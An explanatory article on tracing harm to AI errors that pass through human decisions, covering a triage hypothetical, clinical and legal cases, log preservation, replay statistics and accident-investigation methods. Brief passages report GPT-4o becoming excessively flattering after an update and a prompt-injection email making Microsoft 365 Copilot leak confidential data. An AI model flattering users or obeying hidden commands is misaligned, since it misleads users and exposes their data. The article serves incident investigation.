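# Tracing harm to AI errors that passed through human decisions

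## How an AI error becomes a harm through human decisions

Many AI systems only produce a score, label, draft or recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. Such a system is an *AI component*, meaning that its output is one input to a task that people carry out or sign off. If the output is wrong and somebody later comes to harm, investigators have to work out whether the error contributed. *Attribution* is a finding that an AI error did or did not contribute causally to a particular harm.

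Tracing harm to an AI error is harder when a human decision came between them than when a driverless car hits a wall. The person might have noticed the error, or might have made the same decision without the AI.

In a hypothetical case, a patient with serious heart disease comes to a hospital's emergency department. The triage nurse, who sorts arrivals by urgency, enters the patient's symptoms and vital signs into an AI tool, which labels the patient "low risk". The label is wrong because those symptoms and vital signs called for a higher rating. The nurse sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The death alone would not show that the label was wrong, since a few patients whom a tool correctly rates as low risk also die. The case is also simplified, because in most emergency departments a patient would normally see a doctor before leaving.

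Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. Four of the studies tested how well AI models identified adults who would deteriorate or need critical care. The models' pooled score was 0.874, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). That is a good score, but the models would still rank about one such pair in eight in the wrong order. Ashour and El-Banna add that such scores do not establish better outcomes for patients.

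### Five stages from flaw to harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the route from a flawed system to an injured patient into five stages. The first is an upstream vulnerability, a weakness that exists before the tool produces its output, such as unrepresentative data, a badly chosen prediction target, a software change or corrupted inputs. In the triage case, suppose the developers trained the tool on too few patients whose heart disease causes unusual symptoms. In the second stage, AI behaviour, this weakness leads to an output, here the wrong label. The third stage, human-workflow mediation, is what people do with the output. They may question it, check it, put it off, never look at it, or accept it, as the nurse does here.

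The fourth stage is the effect on a decision or on how the service runs. In this example, the patient goes home instead of into a monitored bed. The fifth stage is the harm, in this case a death. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also count delayed care, unfair access to treatment, breaches of privacy and burdens on staff heavy enough to make care worse.

They offer the pathway as a device for tracing events, without claiming that every event runs in a straight line or that the AI output alone causes the result. Real events can branch, recur, skip a stage or stop short. In variations of the triage story, a second clinician may rely on the label a week later if it goes into the patient's file. If the hospital sets the tool to discharge low-risk patients automatically, the event skips the human stage. The chain stops if the nurse notices that the patient is grey and sweating and calls a doctor.

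Outside medicine, the human part of the chain can be longer. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes how the testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to detect cheating in an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took for their visas. The software searched for the same voice on several recordings, which would suggest that a stand-in had taken the test. It flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. ETS passed the list to the government, which cancelled visas and began deportations. Both reviewers, as well as ETS and the government, had a chance to stop the process before it led to a deportation. Hoffmann classifies the case as a failure of human oversight, although the software was plainly flawed too, and notes that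 several mechanisms of harm can operate at once.

### Wrong outputs without harm, and harm without wrong outputs

Even with good records, harm is difficult to attribute to an AI error. Many wrong outputs never hurt anyone, because somebody catches them or the patient recovers anyway, and a correct output can still lead to harm.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI adviser that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya had built into their patient records. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, and showed its suggestions, which the clinician could use or ignore. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 responses, or 7.8 per cent, contained a potentially harmful recommendation.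 Clinicians did not act on 48 of these recommendations, adopted 42 in part and adopted 25 in full. They therefore acted at least partly on 67 of the 115, but follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

Those numbers are less certain than they look. The physicians worked from written notes, and the researchers concede that they could not know what a clinician already had in mind but had not yet typed when pressing the button. They also audited the cases that the panel had flagged as major safety concerns. Many were judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as an output that endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already entered. That output is wrong, and the patient may well get the wrong treatment, but the clinician made the mistake before the AI responded. To an investigator who had only the AI's text and the final prescription, the AI would appear to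 have caused the error.

An error that someone catches before it causes harm can still count as an "AI hazard." The OECD's guide to definitions, *Name it to tame it*, uses that term for events that could plausibly lead to harm and "AI incident" for events that actually do. If the nurse had called a doctor in time, the wrong label would have been a hazard rather than an incident.

A system can also work as intended and do damage because of the setting into which people have put it, which Hoffmann calls integration harm. Suppose the triage tool correctly marks more patients as high risk than the department has doctors to see. Waiting times grow, and someone further down the queue dies. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give a similar example of a threshold that finds more cases of disease but produces more referrals than the specialists can handle. One of Hoffmann's cases is ShotSpotter, a network of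 microphones for detecting gunfire that the Chicago police introduced in 2016. An evaluation from 2024 found that in the six years after its introduction it led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then reached the scenes of emergency calls later and were less likely to arrest anyone there. The accuracy of the alerts hardly matters here, because an officer responding to one is unavailable for other calls whether the sound was a gunshot or a firecracker.

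In cases like these, there may be no wrong output for an investigator to find. The deployment contributed to the harm, and someone may well have erred in choosing the threshold or the staffing, but that would be a human error in deploying the AI.

### Three questions that people confuse

When a newspaper reports that AI "played a role" in a death, the phrase can cover three separate questions: whether anyone used an AI component, whether an error in its output contributed to the death, and who should answer for it.

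Establishing that AI was used does little to show that it caused the harm. Agweyu and colleagues found that in 362 of the Kenyan consultations, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful course despite helpful guidance from the AI. If one of those patients had died, a reporter could truthfully have written that the clinic used AI and that the patient received bad care, but this would have misled readers about the AI's role.

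Published definitions of an AI incident make the confusion easier. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". An earlier definition by Sean McGregor, from the database's development, was narrower and required that AI had caused, or very nearly caused, the harm. The OECD's definition covers the development, use or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and the European Union's AI Act also uses "directly or indirectly" in its definition of a serious incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts similar wording for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

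Under the OECD's wording, the death after the wrong label and the death in the overlong queue, where every label was right, both count as incidents. That breadth is reasonable for collecting events worth studying, but it means that a database entry does not establish that an AI made an error. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database by mechanism and linked 89 to AI failure, a category that includes errors, malfunctions and bias. Others involved deliberate misuse or systems that people had built to do harm.

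The second question, about causes, rarely has a single answer. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the harm possible or more likely, whether or not it was enough by itself. The wrong label, the nurse's decision to rely on it, a crowded waiting room and the gap in the training data can all be contributing factors in the same death. Counting the nurse's decision as a factor does not make the label any less of one.

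The third question, *responsibility*, is who should answer for the harm. Suppose the hospital allowed the nurse one minute per patient and discouraged staff from overriding the tool. The nurse's decision would still be a link in the causal chain, but many people would hold the hospital responsible rather than the nurse. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals separate the inquiry into what caused a harm from the inquiry into who is responsible for it. Hospitals would review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, in meetings meant for learning rather than blame. Instead of attributing an event wholly to the AI or wholly to the clinician, reviewers would trace where the risk entered and how it travelled from the patient's data to the output, the screen and the clinician's action. Each review would still end with a corrective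 action and a named person to carry it out.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments with British and American volunteers which suggest that people do not naturally keep causation and blame apart. In one scenario, an AI instructs a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the human's causal role at about 83 and the AI's at about 57, with a similar gap for blame. They also rated the human as the bigger cause when the human gave the instruction and the AI did the hacking. Yet when they judged how likely the losses would have been without the human or without the AI, their answers did not differ significantly in either version. They apparently considered the human the bigger cause even though they thought the harm depended on both about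 equally.

The finding may not carry over from a bank robbery to a nurse's honest mistake, and Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI systems about equally. If it does carry over, even in part, people filling in an incident form with one box for "cause" will tend to record a judgement of blame, and they will tend to name a person.

### Under-attribution and over-attribution

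Investigators can fail to name AI as a cause of a harm to which its error contributed (*under-attribution*), or name AI as the cause of a harm that would have occurred anyway or had other causes (*over-attribution*).

In the triage case, under-attribution occurs if the hospital records the death as the nurse's misjudgement and omits the label on the screen, even though the nurse would have kept the patient in if the label hadn't been there. Over-attribution occurs if the family's lawyer blames the tool for the death, even though the nurse had decided to discharge the patient before reading the label or the disease was too advanced for any treatment to help.

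The story so far doesn't show which of these accounts is true. Choosing between them requires estimating what the nurse would have done, and how the disease would have progressed, otherwise. Real records often have the same gap. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports to regulators about AI-enabled medical devices rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow and the user, so the AI can be wrongly blamed or wrongly cleared. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public databases that draw on news reports cover only a fraction of all AI harms.

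## Finding out whether AI was used and preserving the evidence

In the triage case, we know the nurse used an AI tool because the hospital installed it and the label is in the patient's file. Investigators often start with less evidence of AI use. If a doctor pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on a personal phone to draft a discharge letter, the letter looks like any other, and the hospital may not know that AI helped write it.

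Hidden use of this kind is common. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 57 per cent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. Because the survey counted people, it does not show what share of workplace documents contain undeclared AI text, but it is reason enough not to take silence about AI as a sign that nobody used it.

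### The first days of an investigation

Investigators begin by asking everyone who worked on the case which AI tools they used, through whose account, and for which part of the work. A general question such as "did you use AI?" will miss some use, since people may not count a proofreading assistant or the summary at the top of a web search. People answer more freely when an admission is unlikely to get them fired, which is one reason to keep this inquiry separate from any disciplinary one.

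Documents and account records can then confirm or contradict what people remember. A file's version history shows whether a paragraph was typed gradually or added all at once, although pasted text could equally have come from a colleague's email. Browser histories, saved conversations and subscription payments can show which service someone used and when. Sometimes the text itself shows signs of AI use, such as a citation to a publication that does not exist.

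Meanwhile, the logs may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in August 2025 that Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A hospital committee that first meets six weeks after a death could find that the relevant conversation no longer exists. The hospital should therefore tell its IT department, the tool's vendor and the company that runs the model to suspend deletion on the first day, before the interviews are finished. It should also tell them to suspend software updates, which can destroy evidence too. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, advises preserving the system's current state before anyone tries to re-create the failure.

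Investigators also need to record what the person saw on screen, which may differ from what the system stored. A triage tool might save a probability and a list of reasons but show the nurse only a green box labelled "low risk". A screenshot of the same version of the screen, with the same patient's data, shows whether it displayed a warning and whether the nurse had to scroll to find it. Investigators also need timestamps, because if the nurse entered the discharge before the label had loaded, the label cannot have influenced the decision.

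### The Nevada County prosecutors

In Nevada County, California, lawyers and courts have spent more than a year trying to establish whether and how prosecutors used AI. Civil Rights Corps' *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (2026) lists six briefs with false legal citations that the district attorney's office filed in four criminal cases between August and November 2025. Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit, represents one of the defendants, so this is one side's account, but the office has conceded that the citations were seriously wrong.

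One of the briefs, which asked an appeals court to keep a man in jail before his trial, cited three cases that do not exist. The volume and page numbers it gave belonged to real decisions on other subjects, including whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Other briefs contained quotations that do not appear in any judgment, or cited real cases for points those cases never address. Two of the six were amended versions that the office filed to correct earlier mistakes, but they still contained some of those mistakes.

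A judge noticed the false citations in the first brief and raised them at a hearing on 28 August 2025. Defence lawyers found the errors in the other five by looking up the citations by hand. Civil Rights Corps calls automatic AI checkers "notoriously unreliable". In November the district attorney admitted that AI had caused the errors in the first case but denied that his staff had used it in two of the others. The prosecutor who wrote the five later briefs gave courts and opposing lawyers a series of innocent explanations, such as having too many browser tabs open and typing quotation marks instead of italics.

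In February 2026, the office changed its position and acknowledged that the jail brief had "all the markings" of errors from generative AI, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. This is a fairly good inference from the type of mistake. Someone who confuses two browser tabs might attach the wrong page number to a real case, but is much less likely to produce the name of a case that doesn't exist. However, no one can tell from the markings alone which program was used, or which mistakes were the AI's and which were the prosecutor's.

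To find out whether AI had been used, Civil Rights Corps asked the court to order sworn answers about which employees had accounts with AI services, and to obtain all earlier drafts of the briefs. It also proposed testing the browser-tab explanation by requiring the prosecutor to name, for each unrelated case behind a false citation, the criminal matter that had required reading it. The office had meanwhile audited 18 months of its own briefs and reported only minor errors, none due to AI. It did not disclose how many briefs it had checked or how it had ruled out AI.

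The appeals court at first refused to consider sanctions. California's Supreme Court overturned that refusal in January 2026 and pointed out that the appeals court could appoint a referee, since appeals courts are not equipped to take evidence themselves. The facts in dispute were whether the prosecutor had used AI, what supervisors knew when they denied it, and how many other briefs contained similar errors. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that the appeals court appointed a judge in August to investigate, while Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says the court announced that month that it intended to appoint a referee.

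In a sworn statement days before that decision, the prosecutor, who had since left the office, confirmed the use of generative AI and alleged that a supervisor had urged staff to use such tools without any policy or training. But Johnson reports that the former prosecutor, a year after writing the first briefs, could not say with certainty which errors came from AI, which from ordinary drafting mistakes and which from the effects of an illness. Saved drafts and chatbot conversations might have shown where each faulty citation came from.

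The investigation has produced no published outcome. In September 2026, CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* described the district attorney as still facing scrutiny, and Civil Rights Corps lists no findings or sanctions on its page about the case. No one has established that the false citations kept the man in jail, either. The appeals court eventually held his detention unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing, but proving that AI wrote the citations would not show that he would have been released sooner without them.

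These investigators were lucky that anyone with access to a law library can discover that a case does not exist. A wrong triage label or a misleading summary of a patient's history leaves no such clue, so investigators depend much more on what the hospital and its suppliers have kept.

### What to keep, and why

Ezell and colleagues decide which records matter by starting with three groups of possible causes and working out what information would test each one. They designed this framework for AI agents, but much of it applies to simpler tools.

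*System factors* are features of the AI that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every request). They also include the scaffolding, the ordinary code that carries information between the model, the user and other software. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator looking into a bad answer from that week would need to know whether it came from the model before or after the update.

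*Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a false web page or a database that was temporarily unavailable. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders but gives generic advice when the system limits its access. In the hospital, the triage tool might have rated the patient before a blood test result had arrived.

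*Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the AI handled the task. It may overlook an input, misjudge what the input means, choose a poor course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label and do not assume that the AI thinks as people do. Telling these faults apart can require records that outsiders lack. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. It was unclear from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the commands for the user's own or had recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

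The framework mostly requires logs of inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, and details of any outside tools. It covers only what the AI did. When the AI was one component of a larger process, investigators must also trace how a person used its output, so the list below adds records of that person's review and decision.

| What to keep | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Model version | To check whether a recent update introduced the fault, and to run the same model again |
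| Settings | To reproduce the system prompt, the degree of randomness and any threshold that turns a score into a label |
| Full input | To tell a wrong answer from a reasonable answer to wrong or missing information |
| Retrieved documents | To find out whether the error came from a source that the AI looked up |
| Output | To establish the exact wording and what appeared on screen |
| Later edits | To see who added, removed or missed the error |
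| Time spent reviewing | To judge whether the person had a realistic chance to check |
| Decision | To fix what the person did, when, and for what stated reason |

The full input is everything the model received, including earlier messages in the conversation and any text the software added without showing it to the user. It is easy to neglect, but it can show that the person made the mistake before the AI responded, as in some of the Kenyan consultations.

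Some of these records need careful reading. If a screen stayed open for four minutes, the user may have been studying it closely or talking on the telephone. A *reasoning trace*, the text that some models generate before answering, can help investigators examine all three groups of causes. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the trace does not always match the process that produced the answer.

Usually no single organisation holds all the evidence. The hospital has the patient's file and the discharge decision, the vendor has the scaffolding and the change log, and a third company may run the model. Sidhu and colleagues note that organisations deploying AI may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply. They also want investigators to have organisational records, such as documented safeguards, changes made after deployment, and how staff could seek approval or raise a concern.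 These records would show, for instance, whether the hospital had lowered the tool's threshold a month before the death.

A complete log of a triage tool contains private medical histories, so keeping it puts patients' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, while companies keep complete ones for investigators for a limited period, which they can extend if an inquiry begins. They would allow longer storage where mistakes are more likely or more serious. Emergency medicine clearly qualifies, and a hospital that agrees to a zero-retention contract for a triage tool gives up much of its ability to explain a death.

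### Replaying the error

With the right records, investigators can attempt a *replay*, running the same AI system repeatedly on the same input to see how often the error recurs. An error that recurs nearly every time suggests a lasting weakness in the system, while one that recurs rarely suggests that chance played a large part in the original output.

Some tools always give the same output for the same input. One replay is enough for these, and if the result differs from the original, the version, settings or input must have differed too. Generative models usually vary their output because they choose among likely words partly at random. Exponent recommends controlling the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices. Reusing the original seed, if it is on record, may reproduce the original output. But running the model 60 times with one arbitrary seed may produce the same answer 60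 times, which is no more informative than a single run. To measure how often the error occurs, investigators should keep the original settings and let the seed vary.

Suppose they do this with the triage patient's data and the tool gives the correct rating in all 60 replays. It would be tempting to conclude that the tool does not make this error. If its true error rate on this input is *p*, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* correct runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

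(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 60 this gives 4.9 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the answer is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here it gives 3/60, or 5 per cent.

Sixty clean replays are compatible with an error rate of up to about one in twenty. A tool that mislabelled this patient once in every fifty runs would have about a 30 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 60 replays. To bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, investigators would need about 300 clean replays, and for 0.1 per cent about 3,000. Computers can often run that many easily, so investigators have little reason to stop at a handful.

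Replaying the same input shows how often the error occurs, but no number of replays can overturn a reliable record of what happened on the day. If the log shows "low risk", the tool gave that label, even if it would rarely do so again. If no log survives, replays that don't produce the alleged error make it less likely that the error occurred, but don't rule it out. For example, Microsoft failed to reproduce an error that an English police force attributed to the company's Copilot assistant, so it remained unclear whether the error had occurred.

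Replay also requires the original system. Ezell and colleagues call for using the same model version and surrounding software, and for serious incidents they want developers to give investigators secure access to both. But companies regularly update models under an unchanged product name and withdraw older ones. If a newer version makes the same mistake, that is weak evidence about the original, and if it does not, the developer may have fixed the fault in between. The sources a tool consults can also change. A chatbot that searched the web in March may find different pages in September, which prevents an exact replay unless someone saved the pages it used.

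### Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, though the duties have not yet begun. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is much longer than a 30-day default, but a family may take more than six months to learn that AI was involved in a relative's care.

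Article 12 is also fairly general about what the logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require a triage tool to log what the nurse saw or how long the nurse looked at it.

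These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. The Act's list of stand-alone uses names emergency patient triage, which suggests that the earlier date applies to the tool in the hospital example. But many clinical tools are also medical devices, and National Law Review puts those under the later date. Until the duties apply, how long a European hospital can recover a triage tool's logs will depend on its contract with the vendor, its own policies and national law on medical records.

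## Tracing the causes with accident-investigation methods

Investigators can usually work out from logs and interviews what happened and in what order. The method they choose partly determines which of those events and conditions they count as causes. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that an investigator's model of how accidents happen influences both the data they collect and the factors they list as causes. An investigator who thinks of an accident as a chain of events will look for events, and may never ask about conditions such as the staffing budget.

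Safety specialists developed the four methods below for factories, missiles, aircraft and other complex systems. All can be applied to the triage death, but they lead to rather different findings.

### Five whys

The simplest method, which Toyota made famous, is to ask why a problem occurred, then why that happened, and so on about five times. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stops because a fuse has blown. The fuse blew because a badly oiled bearing caused an overload. The pump was drawing too little oil for the bearing because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no filter to keep out metal scraps. Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and it would soon blow again.

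Suppose the hospital tries this after the triage death:

1. Why did the patient die? The heart disease went untreated.
2. Why did it go untreated? The nurse sent the patient home.
3. Why did the nurse do that? The tool's label was "low risk", and the nurse accepted it.
4. Why did the nurse accept a wrong label? The nurse did not check it against the vital signs.
5. Why not? The nurse did not follow the training.

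All five answers may be true, and they lead the hospital to retrain the nurse. But at the third step, the team could have asked why the label was wrong, which would have led to the tool's training data and to the people who bought it without testing it on local patients. At the fifth, the team could have answered that the nurse had one minute per patient, and then asked who set that limit. Three teams could use the method competently and find three different root causes, because it has no rule for choosing which "why" to ask when there are several.

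An investigator can easily stop at "the nurse did not check", because the nurse could have acted differently and so the answer feels complete. In a field guide to investigating human error, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the underlying view the "bad apple theory", which holds that complex systems would work well if not for a few unreliable people. An investigator who holds this view looks for somebody's bad judgement and generally finds it. Five whys works better if the team follows every plausible answer and requires evidence for each, though the result is then close to a fault tree.

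### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top of a diagram and works downwards, asking at each level what could directly produce the event above. Two kinds of *gate* connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur to produce the event above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The branches end at *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further, often because data exist on how frequently they occur.

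In the triage case, the top event is that a patient with the disease dies after the department sends them home. An OR gate below it separates two routes, since the nurse may discharge a patient the tool labelled wrongly or one it labelled correctly. The first route has an AND gate with three events: the tool gives the wrong label, the nurse sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The wrong label has its own OR gate, because it could come from a gap in the training data, a mistyped blood pressure or a test result that had not yet arrived.

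For a single death, the tree is useful even without numbers, because each branch is a hypothesis that the investigator can check against the records. If the saved input shows the correct blood pressure, the investigator can rule out the typing error.

With numbers, the tree gives an estimate of how often a route leads to death. Suppose that 10,000 patients with the disease go through triage with the tool:

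- The tool wrongly labels 10 per cent of them as low risk, which is 1,000 patients.
- Nurses send home 80 per cent of those 1,000, which is 800 patients.
- Of those 800, 10 per cent die, which is 80 patients.

The probability at the AND gate is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.008, and 10,000 × 0.008 = 80 deaths.

The second and third percentages are *conditional*, meaning that each applies only to the patients who remain after the previous step. The 80 per cent is the share of *wrongly labelled* patients whom nurses send home. The share for all patients with the disease would presumably be lower, because many of them are correctly labelled, and would give too few deaths. Using it would also treat the nurse as an independent safeguard, when the nurse decides partly by reading the label.

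Halving the tool's error rate, the share of wrongly labelled patients whom nurses discharge, or the death rate among those who go home would each leave 40 deaths on this route, so the arithmetic gives no reason to call any one of the three events the "real" cause. Having 40 fewer deaths on this route would not necessarily mean 40 lives saved, because some of these patients might have gone home even without the tool, and others might have died in a hospital bed. The tree shows the path that 80 patients took from a wrong label to death, but not what would have happened without the AI error, so it cannot establish whether the error was necessary for those deaths.

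### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, in 2000 for aviation accidents. It gives investigators a fixed list of categories at four levels, which Ezell and colleagues summarise with an example of each:

- *Unsafe acts*, such as errors of skill.
- *Preconditions for unsafe acts*, such as factors in the environment.
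- *Unsafe supervision*, such as a supervisor planning an inappropriate operation.
- *Organisational influences*, such as the organisation's processes.

Investigators normally begin with the act closest to the accident and work outwards, asking at each level which categories the evidence supports. For the triage death, they might record the nurse's decision to discharge the patient as a decision error and the crowded waiting room as a precondition. They might list under supervision that a manager had put one nurse on a shift that needed two, and under organisational influences that the hospital had no process for testing new software.

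An investigator can still stop at the nurse, but a reviewer would notice that three levels of the form were empty. Standard categories also make it easier to count causes across incidents. After 50 incidents, a group of hospitals could see whether understaffing appeared in five or in 40, which would be harder with 50 separate chains of "why" questions.

The AI fits awkwardly into HFACS, which begins with a person's unsafe act. The wrong label has to be recorded as a condition surrounding the nurse's mistake, even if the nurse did exactly what the hospital's instructions required. Ezell and colleagues borrowed the idea of a chain running from organisational practices to individual error, but they put the AI agent's own error closest to the incident. Their version suits an agent that acts alone, but with a triage tool, investigators would need to trace one chain of causes that led to the label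 and another that led to the discharge.

### CAST

Fault trees and HFACS both encourage investigators to look for something that went wrong, such as a faulty part or an unsafe act. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* assumes more broadly that accidents can also come from interactions between components when none has failed. The overlong emergency queue is an example, since every label in it was correct.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2012) devotes a chapter to Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), Leveson's method for investigating accidents. CAST treats safety as a problem of control. People, rules and software are supposed to keep an activity within safe limits, and the investigator asks why they did not.

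Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the procedure with a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in which the crew of a Comair airliner tried to take off from the wrong runway. The analyst first names the hazard, which here was aircraft operating on the wrong runway. The analyst then states the *safety constraint*, the condition that the controls should have enforced, which was that aircraft must not operate on the wrong runway. The analysis starts with the physical process and works outwards through everyone who had some control over it, covering their safety responsibilities, their unsafe actions, their circumstances, and any mistaken beliefs that made those actions seem sensible. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole, such as poor communication, and makes recommendations to address them.

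In the triage case, the hazard is that a patient with a dangerous illness leaves untreated. The constraint is that nobody with signs of serious heart disease goes home before a doctor has seen them. Suppose that interviews and records produce the following:

| Who | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Send urgent cases to a doctor | Discharged the patient | The developers had tested the tool on patients like this one |
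| Hospital | Provide enough staff and check that the tool works | Cut the time for triage when the tool arrived | The tool made triage faster without making it less safe |
| Vendor | Warn users about the tool's weak spots | Did not mention unusual heart symptoms | A clinician would check every label carefully |

The vendor was relying on the nurse to catch errors, while the hospital had bought the tool so nurses could spend less time on each patient. Neither was absurd, but together they left nobody checking for errors. The investigator might also find that the department never learns what happens to the patients it sends home, so if one of them dies elsewhere, the staff go on thinking the tool is reliable.

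Five whys identified one person for the hospital to retrain. The fault tree produced a number and showed which events had to coincide, but it didn't explain the 80 per cent. CAST helps explain why nurses accept so many wrong labels, but it can't be used to work out how many deaths each weakness accounts for. It also takes far longer, and much of it depends on people honestly recalling what they believed at the time.

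The method has also produced longer lists of problems in real hospitals. In 2024 MIT published an analysis by Harrington and colleagues of a medical incident involving laboratory data. They traced it to factors ranging from poor coordination between departments to economic pressures and weak regulation, and made dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the first investigation. In 2025 Thomas and colleagues applied a related method to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that advise clinicians. They found seven recurring weaknesses. For example, staff received feedback late or did not use it, and no one was responsible for the software's clinical rules. Leveson co-wrote both reports. Dozens of recommendations do not show that a hospital prevents more deaths, and a manager who can afford only a few of them still has to choose which to adopt.

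### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The roles were the reverse of those in the triage example. The software was in control, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to catch its mistakes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from sensor data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

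| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
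| 1.5 | It changes to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It changes back to a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the software holds off emergency braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

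Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It expected the driver to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the force of the impact.

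The driver reported using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity. Records from a video service showed that the driver's account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that the *probable cause* was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of distraction by the phone. It also listed five contributing factors. Three were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers, and its failure to do enough about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other two were Herzberg's decision to cross where she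 did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

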